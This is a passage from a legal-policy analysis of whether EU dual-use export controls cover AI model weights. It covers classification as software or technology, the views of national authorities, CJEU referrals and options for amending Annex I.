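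An authority might reply that the weights are technology for developing the tracking software, which is itself on the list, and that 6E001 also covers such technology. That would be convincing if the customer's engineers were going to write the program around the weights, but less so if they only load a finished file. If the radar were designed for military use, the exporter would have to check the military list instead.

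The third model recognises a person's voice in intercepted phone calls, and the company designed it so that police could follow people without their knowledge. Entry 5D001.e of Annex I covers software for law enforcement that can search communications data by details such as a name or phone number, and map a person's contacts or track their movements. A complete product might do all that, but the weights alone only match voices, so the entry would cover them only if the authority classified them together with the search program. Technology entries also cover the development of some listed surveillance products, so a transfer to a company building one would need a separate check.

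If no entry applies, Article 5 can still require a licence. It can cover the weights whether they are software or technology, since both are "items" and an electronic transfer of either is an export. Suppose the customer is an interior ministry that has used intercepted calls to arrest journalists. If the Lyon company learns this, it must notify the French authority, which can then require a licence. If the weights were neither software nor technology, the company could send them by download without a licence, but might need one to mail a drive containing the same file.

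## Who decides what the definition covers, and how it could be changed

Nobody in the EU can give a developer an advance classification of model weights that binds every Member State. The exporter classifies the weights first, a national authority may disagree, and a court decides only if someone brings the dispute to it. Governments could end the uncertainty by changing Annex I, but the wording they chose would determine who needs a licence.

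### From the exporter to the Court of Justice

In Germany, companies are responsible for classifying their own products. If they are unsure whether an item is on the control lists, they can ask the licensing authority, BAFA (the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control), through an enquiry called an *Auskunft zur Güterliste*. A company asking about model weights should describe the file format, the architecture and anything else the customer will receive, because all of these could affect the answer.

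BAFA warns in its leaflet on intangible transfers, *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, that the contents are not legally binding and that courts or prosecutors may interpret the rules differently. If a prosecutor did disagree with the leaflet, having followed it would presumably count in a company's favour.

An exporter can challenge the authority's decision in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a term in the Regulation means. A court of last instance generally has to ask unless the answer is already clear. The national court then applies the CJEU's interpretation to the facts.

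A pending Austrian case described by the law firm CMS has followed this route. A manufacturer wants to send training aircraft, parts and technology to Myanmar, which is under an arms embargo. Military pilots there would do their basic training on the aircraft. The Austrian authority first approved the exports and later prohibited the remaining ones. It argued that the aircraft could serve military purposes even if soldiers only flew over an area and looked out of the window. The manufacturer replied that, by this logic, armed forces could use any item in some way. In August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court referred the question to the CJEU as case C-538/25. It provisionally agreed with the authority, because the definition of dual-use items covers whatever "can be used" for military purposes. No judgment was known by early December 2026.

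The catch-all controls apply only to dual-use items, so the case could affect weights that no control entry covers, even though it is not about software. If the CJEU agrees with the Austrian court, almost any capable model is a dual-use item. If the CJEU instead requires a significant contribution to military capability, exporters of general-purpose models will have a new argument against a catch-all licence requirement.

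It may be a long time before a national court asks the CJEU what "software" means in Annex I. There is no known CJEU ruling on the question, and a company that gets its licence has little reason to keep litigating. The Dutch virus case ended without an answer for much the same reason.

Customs law gives traders more help. They can find the right tariff code for a product using explanatory notes, classification opinions and Commission regulations, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarifies the rules when national courts refer questions to it (CJEU, *Tariff classification of goods*, 2025). A trader can also obtain a tariff decision that binds customs authorities throughout the EU. The Dual-Use Regulation provides no equivalent, so a French authority's answer about model weights does not bind BAFA.

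### What national guidance adds

BAFA does not appear to have published guidance on AI models or their weights. German guidance on ordinary software is still useful because some of it addresses problems that also arise with weights.

Belkaceme (2023), in *Software in der Exportkontrolle*, a non-binding guide for the Stuttgart chamber of commerce, takes the view that for products developers assemble from separate modules, only the state of the product at the time of export matters, even if the assembled product would later match a control entry. On this view, an authority would classify a weights file as it leaves the company, without the inference code that the customer will add. This fits the narrow reading of "program", under which weights sent alone contain no instructions.

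BAFA's leaflet makes it easier to treat weights as technology. Based on the definition in Annex I, it describes technology as knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a *Produkt* (product). The English text uses "goods", so exporters can argue that information needed only to run a program is not technology. That argument is weaker in German because a program can easily be a product. An authority elsewhere could cite the German version because it is equally authentic.

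German practice also seems stricter about access through an interface. According to Belkaceme, letting a customer abroad use listed software on a server is an export even if the customer cannot download it, because someone who can use the software at any time is effectively in the same position as someone who has it. DIGITALEUROPE takes the opposite view, which fits the wording of the Regulation better. A company in Munich should still ask BAFA before offering a listed model as a service.

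Exporters in the Netherlands, France, Sweden or Belgium need an answer from their own authorities, because the German position does not settle the matter for them. SIPRI reports that some states apply the same phrase, "specially designed or modified", more strictly than others. National laws also differ. According to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), fifteen Member States require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter merely has grounds to suspect a weapons-related or other use covered by Article 4. Belgium does so in part, and eleven others, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not.

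Licence requirements could also differ between member states if their authorities classified weights differently. One example is the private model that tracks targets for a listed ground radar. If the French authority regarded its weights as software and Germany's BAFA regarded them as technology, the same file could need a licence when sent from Lyon but not from Munich.

### Commission guidance and the Dual-Use Coordination Group

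The Commission could reduce such differences with guidance on AI models. It issues guidelines and recommendations on best practice together with the Council, as EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* explains. These do not bind national courts, but in *Grimaldi* (1989) the CJEU held that courts must take recommendations into consideration, particularly where these help to interpret national measures or supplement binding EU law. A court would therefore have to consider a recommendation to treat weights as technology, but could reject it if the text of Annex I supported a different reading.

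The Dual-Use Coordination Group would be the obvious body to prepare such guidance. The Commission chairs the group, and national experts meet there to examine any issue in applying the controls. It met eight times in 2024, according to the European Commission. The group can help authorities agree on an interpretation, but it cannot overrule a court.

In the Surveillance Technology Expert Group, Member States and the Commission decide case by case whether particular unlisted products meet the definition of cyber-surveillance items. A similar group could examine a safetensors file, an ONNX file and an adapter, agree on how to classify each, and publish its reasons. These decisions would be more useful to exporters than a general statement that AI models may be software or technology.

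### The argument from legal certainty

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them. It matters here because mistakes can lead to penalties. Member States reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and national agencies imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. The European Commission's totals do not show how many of these cases involved software.

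The principle is especially strict in criminal law. In *X* (1996), a case about Italian rules on work at computer screens, the CJEU held that courts may not extend a criminal provision to a defendant's disadvantage. An engineer who reads that a program is "a sequence of instructions" and then opens a safetensors file will find only labelled numbers. If a court first ruled at the engineer's trial that those numbers were instructions, the engineer could fairly complain that they had no warning.

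Supporters of a broad reading can reply that a law need not be free of doubt. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the CJEU accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a business needs legal advice to understand it. A company that sells tracking models for radars knows its field is sensitive, and it can ask its authority before exporting.

This reply is stronger because authorities rarely see a download. SIPRI notes that they may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. A catch-all control often depends on an authority learning about a planned export and warning the exporter, but if an item is on the list, the exporter must apply for a licence even without a warning.

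That is a good reason to put dangerous weights on the list, but it does not justify reading them into a definition that never mentions them. Exporters apply for a licence only if they realise the list covers their file, and some companies and researchers do not know they are exporters. An unexpected interpretation would mostly affect exporters who already take legal advice. Clear guidance or a new entry would reach more of the others and give everyone fair warning.

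### Routes to a new rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement uses the same definition of software, so changing it there would keep the EU list in line with those of the United States, Japan and other members. But Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia has blocked updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members still agree on some changes, since the EU's 2026 list reflects Wassenaar decisions from 2025.

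The European Commission can amend Annex I, including its definitions, by delegated act. Under Article 17(1), changes must conform to the "obligations and commitments" that Member States have accepted as members of the international groups, as Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* explains. The Commission received this power for five years from 9 September 2021. EU laws usually extend such powers automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but anyone planning to use this route would need to confirm the extension.

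Since 2025 the Commission has also relied on commitments that Member States have accepted without a consensus in Wassenaar. It proposed this in a January 2024 White Paper, and the quantum computer entry, 4A506, was one result. An exporter could object that a state does not accept a commitment "as a member" of Wassenaar if Wassenaar has not agreed to it, but this is probably too strict, because members can make commitments to one another without unanimity. The Parliament and the Council also let the 2025 act take effect.

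This route is fairly quick. The Council's working party had the 2026 update on its agenda in January and April, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), and the new list took effect in November. An entry for model weights could follow the same timetable if enough governments wanted one.

A single Member State can act sooner by adding weights to a national list under Article 9. Hogan Lovells lists France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as states with national controls on emerging technologies, and warns that these controls may differ in wording, legal form and substance. The EU list can later replace them. After the 2025 update, the Netherlands amended its national measures retroactively from the day the new EU list came into force.

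A national entry cannot change the meaning of "software" in Annex I or the Regulation's rule on electronic transmission. A state that listed weights would therefore need to treat them as software or technology; otherwise, its entry might not cover downloads.

The Parliament and the Council could remove that difficulty by amending the Regulation itself to add weights to the rule on transmission, but this would take much longer. The last revision began with a review in 2011, followed by a proposal in 2016 and a new Regulation that applied from September 2021 (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021, *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*).

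Even a modest clarification can fail to become law. According to Bromley and Brockmann, the Commission proposed in 2016 to reword the definition of "export" so that companies could put listed software or technology in a cloud without a licence. Member States disagreed on the approach, and the final Regulation reflects the idea only in the recommendation in recital 11.

### The 2026 evaluation and SIPRI's proposals

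The evaluation that the Commission launched in June 2026 could lead to another revision. It is meant to identify shortcomings in the present system and draw lessons for a more effective one, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The announcement does not mention AI models, but the evaluation covers the whole Regulation, so the Commission could consider AI models.

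The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026, with separate surveys for businesses and researchers (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*). The Commission thinks changes may be needed to address new security threats while reducing administrative burdens, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). These aims can conflict for model weights, because a broad definition would give authorities more control but also make more developers check their files.

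Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI has suggested several more specific changes:

- States could say which end uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.
- They could publish guidance on when models, algorithms and training data count as "required" technology or "specially designed or modified" software.
- Wassenaar or the EU could add entries for sensitive applications such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make models easier to classify.
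- States could extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

None of these proposals requires a new definition of "software". Guidance on the two existing tests would help developers of specialised models most, because their training data and design documents often show what a model is for. It would not settle whether weights are software or technology, which can determine whether the radar model needs a licence. An entry for facial recognition that expressly named weights could settle that question for this one application.

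### Adding weights to the definition of "software"

One option is to extend the definition of "software" to include "the learned parameters of a neural network". This would end the dispute over whether weights are "instructions" and bring them under the existing software entries. Weights specially designed for the use of a listed ground radar would need a licence under 6D002, while most general-purpose models would still match no entry.

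The drafters would have to be careful with the word "learned". A technician calibrating a thermometer may use a computer to fit a straight line, y = ax + b, to measurements, and the computer learns a and b from the data. A single artificial neuron without a cut-off can do the same calculation. A definition that covers every neural network would therefore cover some ordinary calibration data, unless it set a minimum size.

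The change could even weaken some controls. There is a strong case that the weights of the steelmaker's network are technology under 1E001, but no software entry is known to cover programs for making maraging steel. If weights became software, the steelmaker could argue that they were no longer technology. To prevent this, the drafters would need to add that weights can be both software and technology.

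Researchers would lose the exemption for basic scientific research, which applies only to technology. A university that trained weights specially for a listed sensor might need a licence to send them to a colleague in Brazil, even if the work had no practical aim. Open-weight developers would keep the public domain exemption, except in Category 0, but most would not need it because no entry covers their models.

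### Naming weights in 'technical data'

A smaller change would add "model weights" to the examples of 'technical data', which already include "models" and "tables". This would confirm that weights can be technology in recorded form. They would still have to meet the rest of the definition and, for most technology entries, the "required" test. The steelmaker's network would probably meet both, while a general-purpose chatbot usually would not.

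This option would burden researchers and open-weight developers the least, because they could use the exemptions for basic research and the public domain, including in Category 0. Retail sellers would have no exemption of their own, but few of them sell weights that are peculiarly responsible for a listed performance.

The amendment would also change little, because the present list of examples is open-ended and arguably covers weights already. An authority could still treat the same file as software unless the drafters ruled that out, and the radar weights might still need no licence if the customer only wanted to operate the radar.

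### A separate entry with a threshold

A separate entry could control the weights of very capable models directly, without asking whether they are "required" for some other item. The abandoned US entry worked this way, with a threshold based on training calculations. EU drafters could borrow a lower figure from the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. With the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each fragment of text, a model with 70 billion weights reaches that threshold after

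10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 trillion fragments.

This kind of threshold is easy to check but measures danger poorly. If the steelmaker's network had a million weights and trained on a billion examples, the same estimate would give 6 × 10¹⁵ calculations, less than a billionth of the threshold. A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and reproduce some of its abilities with far less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a test network, would fit the purpose of the controls better. But developers and authorities would have to agree on the test, and a developer might not know the result until training had finished.

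The entry would also need a rule for adapters. If only the adapter's own training counted, a company could send a customer an adapter for a controlled model without a licence. Counting the original model's training as well could make a hobbyist's small adapter a controlled item.

The drafters would do better to put an entry for model weights under technology than under software. If weights were classed as software, those sold online could qualify for the retail exemption, which would defeat much of the entry's purpose. That exemption does not cover technology, though the exemptions for basic research and the public domain would remain available. The drafters should also specify in the entry that the weights it covers are technology, so that the rule on electronic transmission applies to them.

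Most researchers would notice little difference, because few train models of this size. Those who share a laboratory's unpublished weights with colleagues abroad would need to check whether the work counted as basic research. If it did not, they might need a licence.

The effect on open-weight developers would depend on how the drafters treated first publication. The public domain exemption probably does not cover the initial upload of listed weights, and the usual licences are poorly suited to it. An individual licence covers one end user or consignee outside the EU, while a global licence can cover several destinations but requires an internal compliance programme. A note exempting publication would solve this problem for open-weight developers, but it would also let a company release the most dangerous weights to everyone even when it could not send them to one customer. Drafters who wanted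 to control such releases would need a new kind of licence for publication.

| File | Added to "software" | Named in 'technical data' | Separate entry above 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calibration numbers for an ordinary thermometer | No licence, though perhaps software | No licence | No licence |
| Tracking weights for the owner of a listed ground radar | Licence under 6D002 | Probably no licence | Present uncertainty remains |
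| Network for making listed maraging steel | Might escape 1E001 | Probably a licence under 1E001 | Present rules still apply |
| Unpublished general model trained with 10²⁶ calculations | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence |
| First public release of that model | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence unless a note exempts publication |

A separate entry is the best choice for controlling the most capable general models, because it leaves the definition of "software" unchanged and exporters would know in advance what it covers. It would not cover the radar weights. For those, the drafters could copy their approach to detector libraries and add a technology entry for data that enables listed equipment to perform a controlled function.
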